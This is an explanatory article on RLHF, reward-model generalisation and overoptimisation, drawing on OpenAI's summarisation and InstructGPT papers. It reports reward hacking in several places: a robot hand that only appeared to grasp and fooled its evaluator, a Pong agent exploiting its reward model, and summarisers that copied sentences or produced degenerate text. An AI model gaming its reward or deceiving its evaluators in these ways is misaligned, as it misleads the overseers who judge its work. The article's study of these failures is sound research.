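# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the generalisation of reward models

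## The two training stages, and why the second depends on the first

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. In the first stage, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use those comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives any response a single score. (Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls it a preference model in its papers.) In the second stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. OpenAI first showed the method working on language models in its summarisation experiments of 2019 and 2020, and ChatGPT made it famous at the end of 2022.

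Developers now use RLHF alongside other methods. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the training that follows a model's first and largest phase into imitation of example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF is the main method for training on preferences, and developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as a test, such as whether an explanation suits the person who asked for it.

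Human judges can compare only a small sample of the responses a model might give. The reward model alone scores the rest, so the outcome depends on *reward-model generalisation*, which is how well its scores match the judges' preferences on prompts and responses that are not in the labelled data.

### From predicting text to answering people

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called this objective misaligned because it differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

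Lambert illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained only to predict the next token, correctly completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with RLHF and other later training, also named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms, and stopped after two sentences. A web page that opened with those words might well continue as the base model did, but someone asking the question would not want that.

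Prompting alone closes some of this gap. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave Anthropic's models a prompt containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. The larger models then did better on tests of alignment, with little or no loss of ability elsewhere. The researchers still expected prompting to have limits. A prompt may only get a model to imitate some blend of its training text, and a model that imitates a modest expert can sound honest while falsely implying that it can book a flight.

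They also compared imitating good examples with learning from preferences. The two methods did about equally well where an answer was simply right or wrong, but learning from preferences did much better where quality is a matter of degree, as it is in writing summaries and in most of what people want from an assistant.

The same paper set out the goal that later RLHF papers adopted: an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless.

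- **Helpful** means making a clear attempt at the task, as concisely and efficiently as possible, asking for details when they are missing, and ideally redirecting an ill-informed request. Their example is someone who wants to build a website in assembly language.
- **Honest** means giving accurate information with calibrated confidence, so that claims made with 80% confidence turn out true 80% of the time. It also covers what the assistant conveys about its own abilities and knowledge.
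- **Harmless** means avoiding offence and discrimination, declining to help with dangerous acts, and taking care with advice that could have serious consequences.

These criteria can conflict for a single person, since an honest answer may hurt that person's feelings. They conflict more seriously between people, as when one person wants help building a bomb to use on others. Askell and colleagues conceded that all three criteria are at least somewhat subjective, that ideas of harm vary between cultures, and that whoever deploys a model has to take responsibility for the definition.

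RLHF leaves it to whoever compares the responses to weigh helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness against one another. The label records only which response the judge preferred, so it doesn't show which of the three decided the choice.

### Three steps or two

Researchers count the stages of RLHF differently. Ouyang and colleagues counted three. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by their labellers (*supervised fine-tuning*), then trained a reward model, and then applied reinforcement learning. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, listed two, because they had no stage of training on human-written demonstrations at Anthropic. They started from a model already trained to behave as if a prompt of good conversations preceded every input. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning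 from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, use both counts. They call the whole of training a "three-stage pipeline" and use "two-stage RLHF" for the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

Training on human preferences needs a starting model that already answers questions in roughly the right form, or judges would have nothing worth comparing. Supervised fine-tuning is one way to get such a model. Liu and colleagues explain that developers don't stop there because good demonstrations are expensive and, for qualities like tone or creativity, no single answer is the correct one to imitate. People find it much easier to say which of two answers they like better than to write an ideal one.

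### Stage one: turning comparisons into a score

The raw material is the *preference pair*: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which a judge preferred. A score has to come out of these pairs, and nearly everyone gets it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each response a strength, and suppose that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is the exponential of its score r, this becomes

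P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores predict that judges will split evenly between the two responses. A gap of 1 predicts that they will prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 4 predicts 98%.

To train the reward model, developers take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. They then adjust the whole model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. For each pair this means reducing the loss

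loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The loss is 0.13 when the model scores the judge's choice 2 points above the other response, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when it scores the judge's choice 2 points lower. The size of the loss gradient with respect to each score equals one minus the probability the model gave to the judge's choice, so the pairs it still gets wrong have the most effect on training. Judges produce more comparisons when they rank several responses at once. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine responses to a prompt, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs.

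Only differences between scores affect the loss, as Liu and colleagues stress, so the zero point is arbitrary. Judges compare only responses to the same prompt, so the data also cannot show whether a 3 on a cooking question is as good as a 3 on a legal one.

The formula also assumes that all judges share one scale. If half of them like short answers and half like long ones, the best-fitting gap is zero, as it would be if nobody cared about length.

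### Stage two: raising the score

Reinforcement learning texts call the thing under training a *policy*. Here the policy is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution π over responses to a prompt. The model from which the training starts is the *reference policy*, π_ref. The obvious aim would be to make the average score as high as possible. But the score is only an estimate of what people want, and a policy that drifts far from its starting point can collect high scores through the reward model's weaknesses. So developers subtract a penalty for drift:

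objective = average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The *KL divergence* measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses y that the trained policy produces, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If every response the trained policy produces is ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The coefficient β is the penalty subtracted from the reward for each nat of divergence.

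This objective has an exact solution:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

To prove this, let Z be the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and let q be the distribution obtained by dividing each term by Z. The objective can then be rewritten as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ q). Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals q, so q maximises the objective.

So the best policy under this objective is the old policy with its output probabilities reweighted according to the learned reward. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls this reweighting exponential tilting and warns that it can amplify errors when the learned reward differs from true quality.

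In the formula, each extra point of score multiplies a response's relative probability by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A response that is a million times rarer than another under the reference policy needs a score advantage of 13.8 × β to become equally likely. When β is 0.1, that advantage is 1.4 points, which corresponds to an 80% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula. At this β, an ordinary-sized error in one score is enough to make a very rare response common.

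Nobody can compute Z for a real language model because there are too many possible responses. Developers instead approximate the solution by trial and error. Early systems used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). In outline, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the finished text, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty from the score. A separate network, the value function, predicts this result, and the advantage is the actual result minus the prediction. PPO makes the tokens of a response more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

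PPO takes its name from a cap on each update. The algorithm tracks the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the response was sampled. Once that ratio has moved in the desired direction past a set margin, say 20%, the token adds nothing more to the policy's updates from that batch. Lambert describes this as a region of trust around the old policy. The cap limits how far the policy moves in one update, while the KL penalty limits how far it ends up from where it began. A newer related algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, drops the value function and instead compares each response's reward with the average for several others to the same prompt.

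Real runs also stop long before they reach the exact solution, and stopping early sometimes matters more than the penalty. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001, and their policies typically stayed within 100 nats of the starting policy. The penalty therefore usually lowered the score by no more than about 0.1 points, and they suspected that it might be unnecessary. The policies must have stayed close to the start mainly because of when training stopped.

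Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In *best-of-n*, the model samples n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues most often used n = 16. The method is simple and robust, but each answer takes n times as much computation to generate. It depends on the reward model in the same way as PPO, because both select for whatever scores highest.

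### What the reward model has to get right

Askell and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to preference modelling, since recognising good behaviour should be closely related to producing it. This optimistic case for RLHF is reasonable, but it leaves open which responses the reward model must be able to judge. The usual test is *held-out accuracy*, the share of unseen preference pairs that the reward model orders as the judge did. Those pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs, whereas in stage two the reward model must score responses from a different source, the policy being trained.

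Bai and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 137,000 prompts from their labelled data and 369,000 written by a language model. No person had compared responses to the model-written prompts, which made up nearly three quarters of the total. The researchers reported that training was about equally efficient on both sets. This is reassuring, but the model-written prompts imitated human ones and so were not very different from them.

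**New responses.** Even on a prompt that judges have seen, the policy soon writes responses they have not seen. In InstructGPT, most of the comparisons were between responses from the supervised models, and reinforcement learning then moved the policy away from those models. This creates a *distribution shift*, a difference between the responses the reward model was trained on and those it later has to score. In most of machine learning, such shifts happen because the world changes after training, but here the training itself causes the shift by pushing the policy toward responses that the reward model scores highly.

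If every score is the true value plus an error, and the errors average out to zero, the responses with the highest scores will still be overrated on average, because a lucky error can put a response among them. An optimiser that selects for high scores therefore also selects for errors that raise the score. Bai and colleagues likewise noted that in their own system, reinforcement learning may exploit any failure of the reward model's robustness to gain more reward without producing behaviour that human evaluators rate as better.

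If training works, the policy's typical response scores higher than almost anything in the labelled data. The reward model then has to rank excellent responses against each other, when it has mostly learned to tell mediocre ones from poor ones. Bai and colleagues found that the difference between two responses' scores predicted people's choices well, but they trusted this only within the range of scores they had checked. When they tested only pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, the reward model's accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

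That fall is weaker evidence than it looks, as they explained. Good responses may be harder to tell apart, and the data contain few of them, but two high-scoring responses also tend to have similar scores, and pairs with similar scores are hard to rank anywhere on the scale. They proposed continuing to collect comparisons on the current policy's responses, so that the labelled data cover higher-scoring responses as the policy's scores rise.

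A reward model can meet one of the demands without meeting the other. A policy can give a strange new response to a familiar prompt and get a middling score, or it can give an ordinary response to a new kind of prompt.

Mistakes in the labels are a different problem from all of these, because even a reward model that generalised perfectly would reproduce the judges' errors. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often chose responses with broken web addresses. The team's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Some of that disagreement must be carelessness and some must be difference of taste, but the figure does not separate the two.

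Noisy labels also make held-out accuracy hard to interpret. The labellers who produced Ouyang and colleagues' training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If each label is an independent draw from the same underlying odds, even the best possible predictor would match one labeller's choice only 73% to 84% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread across the pairs. Their reward models reached 72.4% on labellers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% on labellers whose choices were not. These accuracies may be close to the maximum possible, even though they look low. The small drop between them suggests that the reward models generalise well to new labellers, but it doesn't measure how well they judge responses from a policy that has changed during reinforcement learning.

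### An example with three responses

In a toy example, a prompt has three possible responses: a vague one, a sound one, and a fluent one that relies on invented facts. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. Their true values, meaning the scores that careful judges' preferences would support, are 0, 2 and −3. The reward model scores them 0, 2 and 4, so it is correct about the first two but badly overrates the third.

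The mistake is easy to make because the labelled data may not include the invented response. If the prompt contributes only one pair of sampled responses, the chance that the pair includes it is about 4%. When it is missing, the reward model estimates its score from other prompts, where fluent, detailed responses were usually better.

With β at 1, the solution gives weights of 0.60 × exp(0) = 0.60 for the vague response, 0.38 × exp(2) = 2.81 for the sound one and 0.02 × exp(4) = 1.09 for the invented one. Dividing each weight by their total, 4.50, gives the new probabilities. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β. Its last column shows the reward model's accuracy on pairs of two different responses drawn from the policy in that row.

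| Policy | Vague | Sound | Invented | KL (nats) | Expected score | Expected true value | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.600 | 0.380 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 92% |
| β = 2 | 0.337 | 0.580 | 0.083 | 0.17 | 1.49 | 0.91 | 72% |
| β = 1 | 0.133 | 0.624 | 0.243 | 0.71 | 2.22 | 0.52 | 31% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.256 | 0.736 | 2.52 | 3.46 | −1.70 | 1% |

The expected score rises in every row. The true value rises at first, because the early gains come mostly from replacing vague answers with sound ones, and then collapses. Researchers call the quantity being optimised the *proxy reward* and the standard it is meant to represent the *gold reward*. *Overoptimisation* is training past the point where the gold reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Later experiments measured such curves on actual reward models, using a simulated human judge.

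The reward model is the same in every row of the table, but its accuracy changes because accuracy also depends on where the responses come from. The model orders the vague–sound pair correctly and gets both pairs with the invented response wrong. Under the reference policy, the vague–sound pair makes up 92% of differing pairs, so the model would score well on a held-out test. Under the last policy, nearly every differing pair includes the invented response, and accuracy is about 1%.

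The covariance between score and true value under the current policy predicts more exactly when the expected true value starts to fall. As 1/β increases, the expected true value changes at a rate equal to this covariance. In the example, the covariance starts at 0.69, reaches zero just before β falls to 2, and is negative from then on. A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still have a negative covariance if the few responses it overrates are bad enough and common enough under the current policy.

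Rarity offers limited protection. If the invented response is a hundred times rarer, with a reference probability of 0.0002, it accounts for under 3% of the output at β = 0.5 but about 61% at β = 0.25. Best-of-n sampling has a similar problem. With the original probabilities, the expected true value falls from 1.35 for the best of 4 samples to 0.62 for the best of 16 and −1.63 for the best of 64, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an invented response.

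The example is deliberately extreme, and a milder error would do less damage. As β approaches zero, the policy gives only the response with the highest score, so the outcome depends on how good that response really is. If the invented response had been worth 1.5 instead of −3, the reward model would still have wrongly ranked it above the sound one, but hard optimisation would have lowered the true reward by only half a point compared with always giving the sound answer.

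Finally, suppose the judges had often seen the invented response and been fooled by it. Their labels would then support a score of 4, and the reward model would agree with them on which response is better in every pair. Its held-out accuracy would be as high in the bottom row of the table as in the top row, but the expected true value at β = 0.5 would still be −1.70.

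## OpenAI's summarisation experiments, 2019 to 2020

OpenAI took its method for language models from earlier work with DeepMind on video games and simulated robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training agents that never saw the true score of the task. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices, and the person kept judging new clips as reinforcement learning changed the agent.

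The method needed little human effort, with people judging less than 1% of what the agents did. With 700 comparisons per task, agents in eight simulated robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed in seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score, but in Qbert the agent never got past the first level. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

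OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the same research, describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. As *When Your AIs Deceive You* explains, the evaluator saw the scene from one angle and could not tell this from a real grasp. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

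The other failure came from a test in which the reward model learned only from clips gathered at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. A program had supplied the labels using the true game score, so human error, which caused the robot hand failure, cannot explain this one. The reward model had learned part of the true reward from early play and generalised badly to later play. Christiano and colleagues concluded from the Pong case that people should keep giving feedback throughout reinforcement learning.

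### Summarisers that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They chose four tasks: continuing a passage of fiction cheerfully, continuing it with vivid physical description, summarising Reddit posts, and summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For each label, a contractor picked the best of four outputs.

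The two style tasks needed only 5,000 labels. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% of the time for description. Using 20,000 labels gave no clear improvement. Collecting all the labels before reinforcement learning worked as well as collecting them during it.

For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues used up to 60,000 labels and retrained the reward model 19 times as the policy changed. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. The researchers rightly found these figures worrying, because the policy was mostly copying. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. It skipped greetings and other preamble, but so did the model they started from. Labellers still slightly preferred a baseline that copied the first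 three sentences.

Part of the explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The researchers checked 30 of the policy's summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate. A model trained to imitate human summaries got only 8 and 19 right, because it paraphrased badly and often mixed up names.

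Labellers ranked copied sentences above summaries written by people, a preference that accuracy alone does not explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copying because it was quick. Agreement rates support this suspicion. When choosing among four outputs, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labellers only about 40%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The reward model seems to have learned the labellers' preferences well, but these differed from the preferences the researchers wanted it to learn.

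OpenAI also trained summarisers on 60,000 labels gathered entirely from the original model's outputs. Labellers preferred the policy trained with continuing feedback 64% of the time on Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71%) and 65% on news. Summaries from the policy trained without continuing feedback were often inaccurate. This fits the Pong result, but the evidence is weak because results varied a lot between training runs, and on Reddit posts the policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

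Continuing feedback required labels during training, so the team often discovered poor labelling only after the reward model had learned from it. Ziegler and colleagues proposed instead to collect a batch of labels, train the reward model on it, train the policy with the reward model fixed, and then collect another batch on the new policy's outputs.

During the project, a coding error made a policy seek low rewards while still keeping its output close to natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only when training had finished.

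### A second attempt with better labels

The next year, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, adopted the batch plan and used larger models from the GPT-3 family, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They worked with Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). After filtering, they had 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships, so the sample was narrow even for Reddit.

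OpenAI put most of its new effort into the labels. According to its paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. Each labeller first received paid training in which the researchers explained their own choices. To compare two summaries, the labeller wrote down what each seemed to mean before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. The labeller then read the post and used a nine-point scale to record which summary they preferred and how confident they were. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could measure agreement and dismiss the weakest labellers.

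On a subset of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The full dataset contained 64,832 comparisons, most of them judged by one person. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team spent its money on more comparisons instead.

The researchers started with models trained to imitate the Reddit summaries, then trained them further using PPO with a KL penalty. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy reached about 70%, or 65% after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries. Its summaries got full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, against 23% for the human summaries.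 It also copied slightly less from the posts than the imitation-trained model of the same size, so it didn't have the main fault of the 2019 summarisers.

Two objections limit what follows from these wins. The first is that the labellers who judged the final summaries came from the same pool whose comparisons had trained the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues had called this practice "perilous" because it shows only that a policy suits those people. The researchers agreed with the labellers on 73% of comparisons in the main evaluation, which partly answers this objection. The second is that the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and the team could not afford to pay for as much work on high-quality example summaries for a model to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that training on comparisons beats imitating Reddit users' often careless summaries, but not that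 it beats imitating carefully written ones.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reported a close reproduction of the Reddit work on several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models.

**Transfer to news.** The researchers then tested the policies on CNN and Daily Mail articles without further training. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries an average of 5.25. A model of the same size trained to imitate Reddit summaries scored 4.41, and one trained on news summaries scored 5.40. The human-written news summaries scored 5.54. The policy's summaries were only a little over half as long as the human-written ones, and longer summaries tended to score higher.

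This is good evidence that the training taught something about summarising in general, though the human summaries were easy to beat. Copying an article's first three sentences scored 6.23. The researchers examined 20 cases where labellers strongly preferred those sentences to the human summary. In 13 of them the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained facts missing from the article. The human summaries were originally highlights on a news site, often written for people who had already read the headline.

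### What the reward model had learned

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons to see what made them more accurate. Doubling the data raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If those rates held across the full range, the eightfold increase in data would have added a little over 3 points and the roughly eightyfold increase in size about 11. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was almost as accurate as a single labeller.

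The table compares that model with its judges on three sets of summaries. The last column shows how often a labeller chose the longer summary.

| Source of both summaries | Labellers agree with each other | Reward model agrees with labellers | Longer summary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, before reinforcement learning | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
| Reddit, after reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 62.3% | 55.8% |
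| News articles | 66.9% | 66.5% | 62.4% |

The reward model's labelled data included no news, yet on news summaries it agreed with labellers almost exactly as often as they agreed with each other. However, the last column shows that always choosing the longer summary would have done only about 4 points worse than the reward model on news, compared with 13 points worse on the Reddit summaries in the first row. Some of the reward model's success on news may therefore come from a length bias that happened to suit the new task.

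The middle row is the most relevant to reward-model generalisation because the optimised policy wrote its summaries. Accuracy was about 7 points lower there than in the first row, which is a rough estimate of what *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the generalisation gap. But the labellers' agreement with each other also fell, by about 10 points, with a standard error of 6 points on the middle row's agreement figure. The optimised policy's summaries may simply have been harder to tell apart, as Bai and colleagues at Anthropic later suspected of high-scoring responses in their own work.

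Held-out accuracy cannot show which features a reward model relies on, so the researchers also built test pairs with a known right answer. They asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits. Other people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped the people's roles in a summary, so that the wrong person performed the action, the model scored the original higher in 97.2% of cases, which shows that it was responding to meaning as well as style.

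The reward model undervalued improvements that made a summary shorter. People still preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. (The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for these edits, with the same pattern.) Cruder changes also led to errors. The larger model scored a post's title above the same title written twice in only 58.4% of cases. The smaller model tended to favour summaries that asked for advice. The researchers took human summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for help, and added "What should I do?" The smaller model scored the altered summary higher about two thirds of the time. This may be because it was trained mostly on posts about relationship problems, where a good summary often does end by asking what to do.

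### Optimising past the peak

These weaknesses matter only if a policy exploits them. Stiennon and colleagues measured how far a policy could be optimised against a reward model before people judged its outputs to be worse. The result was probably the first overoptimisation curve for a language model with human judges.

The researchers took an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about three quarters of the final number of comparisons. They used PPO to train several policies against it, all from the same starting model, and varied the KL coefficient β to control how hard each one optimised. The policies trained with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended with KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the starting model. The most extreme policy reached 250 nats, compared with 14 and 18 for the two policies behind the main results.

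Labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones to measure how often they preferred the policy's. The reward model's scores gave a predicted rate for the same comparisons. Both rates rose with light optimisation. With more optimisation, the actual rate fell behind the predicted one, peaked and then declined, while the predicted rate kept rising. OpenAI reported that the summaries at this peak had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones. The reward model had few human summaries above that level to learn from.

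Past the peak, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. Optimising the policy further therefore made its summaries worse, whereas an uninformative reward model would have left their quality flat.

The failure is easy to see in the 250-nat policy's summaries. For a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Nearly every published example follows the same template, in which someone does something "stubbornly", followed by a row of question marks, a list of things badly affected, and a profane plea for change that usually ends in "pls" or "halp". The researchers noted that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. The closing pleas resemble the pointless question that the smaller reward model wrongly rewarded in the earlier test. The overoptimised policy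 may have exploited the same weakness to a greater degree, although the two tests probably used different versions of the reward model.

The labelled data help to explain why nothing stopped this. The early reward model was trained on some summaries from optimised policies, but none of those policies had moved more than about 3 nats from its starting model. No earlier policy had produced the strange template, so labellers had never been asked whether they liked it.

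The team found the same failure when they optimised ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. They used ROUGE to choose the best of up to 2,048 samples, and quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models they tested. ROUGE also agreed with labellers less often as the summaries improved, falling from about 57% of the time on the imitation-trained models' summaries to about 50%, no better than chance, on those of the policy trained with human feedback.

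The experiment showed that overoptimisation happens with real people's preferences and a reward model that performs respectably on held-out pairs. It also showed that moderately optimising an imperfect reward model can produce large gains, so the practical problem is knowing when to stop. KL divergence from the starting model is an imperfect guide to this. At the same average score, best-of-n and PPO produced summaries of similar quality, even though PPO had moved further from the starting model.

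It was much less clear how far the result extends, because the curve comes from one narrow task and a small, early reward model. Most of the comparisons the team added afterwards involved summaries from policies optimised against that model, as the Pong result had suggested they should. The paper has no matching PPO curve for the final reward models, so it doesn't show how far the new labels, or a larger model, would have moved the peak. Finding out would have taken a lot more human labelling, since people have to judge a new policy's summaries for every point on such a curve.

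## InstructGPT, 2022

After training summarisers with RLHF, OpenAI used the method to train GPT-3 to follow whatever instructions its customers typed. It called the resulting models InstructGPT. A single reward model had to score responses to many kinds of request. Summarisation made up only 4.2% of the customer prompts in its data, while open-ended writing, such as stories and advertisements, made up 45.6%. The rest included factual questions, brainstorming, chat and rewriting.

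Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models. People seldom gave plain instructions to GPT-3, so labellers wrote the first prompts themselves. OpenAI used these to train an early InstructGPT, released it in beta in early 2021, and collected the instructions customers gave it.

Ouyang and colleagues assembled a separate set of training prompts for each step:

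| Step | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of several responses |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

OpenAI split the data by customer, so no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. A good test result therefore shows that the training generalised to new customers, but not that it would generalise to a different kind of customer.

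About 40 contractors wrote the example answers and ranked the responses. They had passed a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognised sensitive content and how often their rankings matched the researchers'. For the training data, the researchers told them to put helpfulness first when it conflicted with truth or safety. For the final evaluations, the researchers reversed this priority, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they ultimately cared about. The reward model thus learned a slightly different standard from the one labellers later applied to the finished policy.

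### Learning from rankings

If a labeller ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D, the ranking implies six preferences: A over B, C and D; B over C and D; and C over D. Ranking K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, minus any ties, which the researchers dropped.

These pairs are not independent. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass could update the reward model eight times on the same response. The reward model already tended to overfit if it saw its data more than once, and this repetition made it overfit within a single pass.

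The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together and make a single update from their average loss:

loss for one prompt = average over its pairs of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

InstructGPT's reward model scored each response once and reused that score in every pair containing it, which saved a lot of computation. Averaging the loss over each prompt's pairs gave a prompt with 36 pairs the same weight as one with six. Accuracy on unseen comparisons improved greatly with this method. The reward model therefore had less to learn from than the number of pairs suggests, and the 33,207 prompts are a better guide to how varied its data were.

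Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could sometimes predict the labels better, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for PPO's value function. Using a reward model and value function of that size would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments the smaller reward model led to equally strong policies, so a reward model can usefully score the outputs of a policy almost thirty times its size. Those experiments compared the policies' overall strength, so they do not show whether a larger reward model would have detected rarer mistakes.

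### What labellers thought of the result

Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, which fell to 71% when GPT-3 received a *few-shot* prompt, one with examples of following instructions. The test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

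GPT-3 is a weak baseline because it had not been trained to follow instructions. A better test of RLHF compares InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate labellers' answers. Labellers preferred InstructGPT in 73% of those comparisons, though some of that margin may come from the extra human work of ranking answers.

The researchers also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. These models won 30% and 27% of comparisons against the same imitation-trained model. Public collections favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these two made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. For open-ended requests, a modest number of judgements on realistic prompts helped more than about a million examples of less relevant tasks.

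InstructGPT was generally more truthful than GPT-3, but the gains were uneven. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarising, it invented content 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the paper's introduction reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, while the results section calls the improvements "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than GPT-3 of the same size.

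InstructGPT's toxicity relative to GPT-3 depended on the instruction. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for offensive text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. This is to be expected from training that rewards doing what the user asks. In one published example, InstructGPT answered a question about shoplifting with practical tips, including bribing or threatening an employee.

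The researchers found no clear improvement in bias. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in a detail such as the gender of a mechanic, and measured how evenly the model split its probability between the two. InstructGPT's split was no more even than GPT-3's, and asking it to be respectful made the split less even. The measure is crude because it counts any confident choice as bias, whether or not it follows a stereotype.

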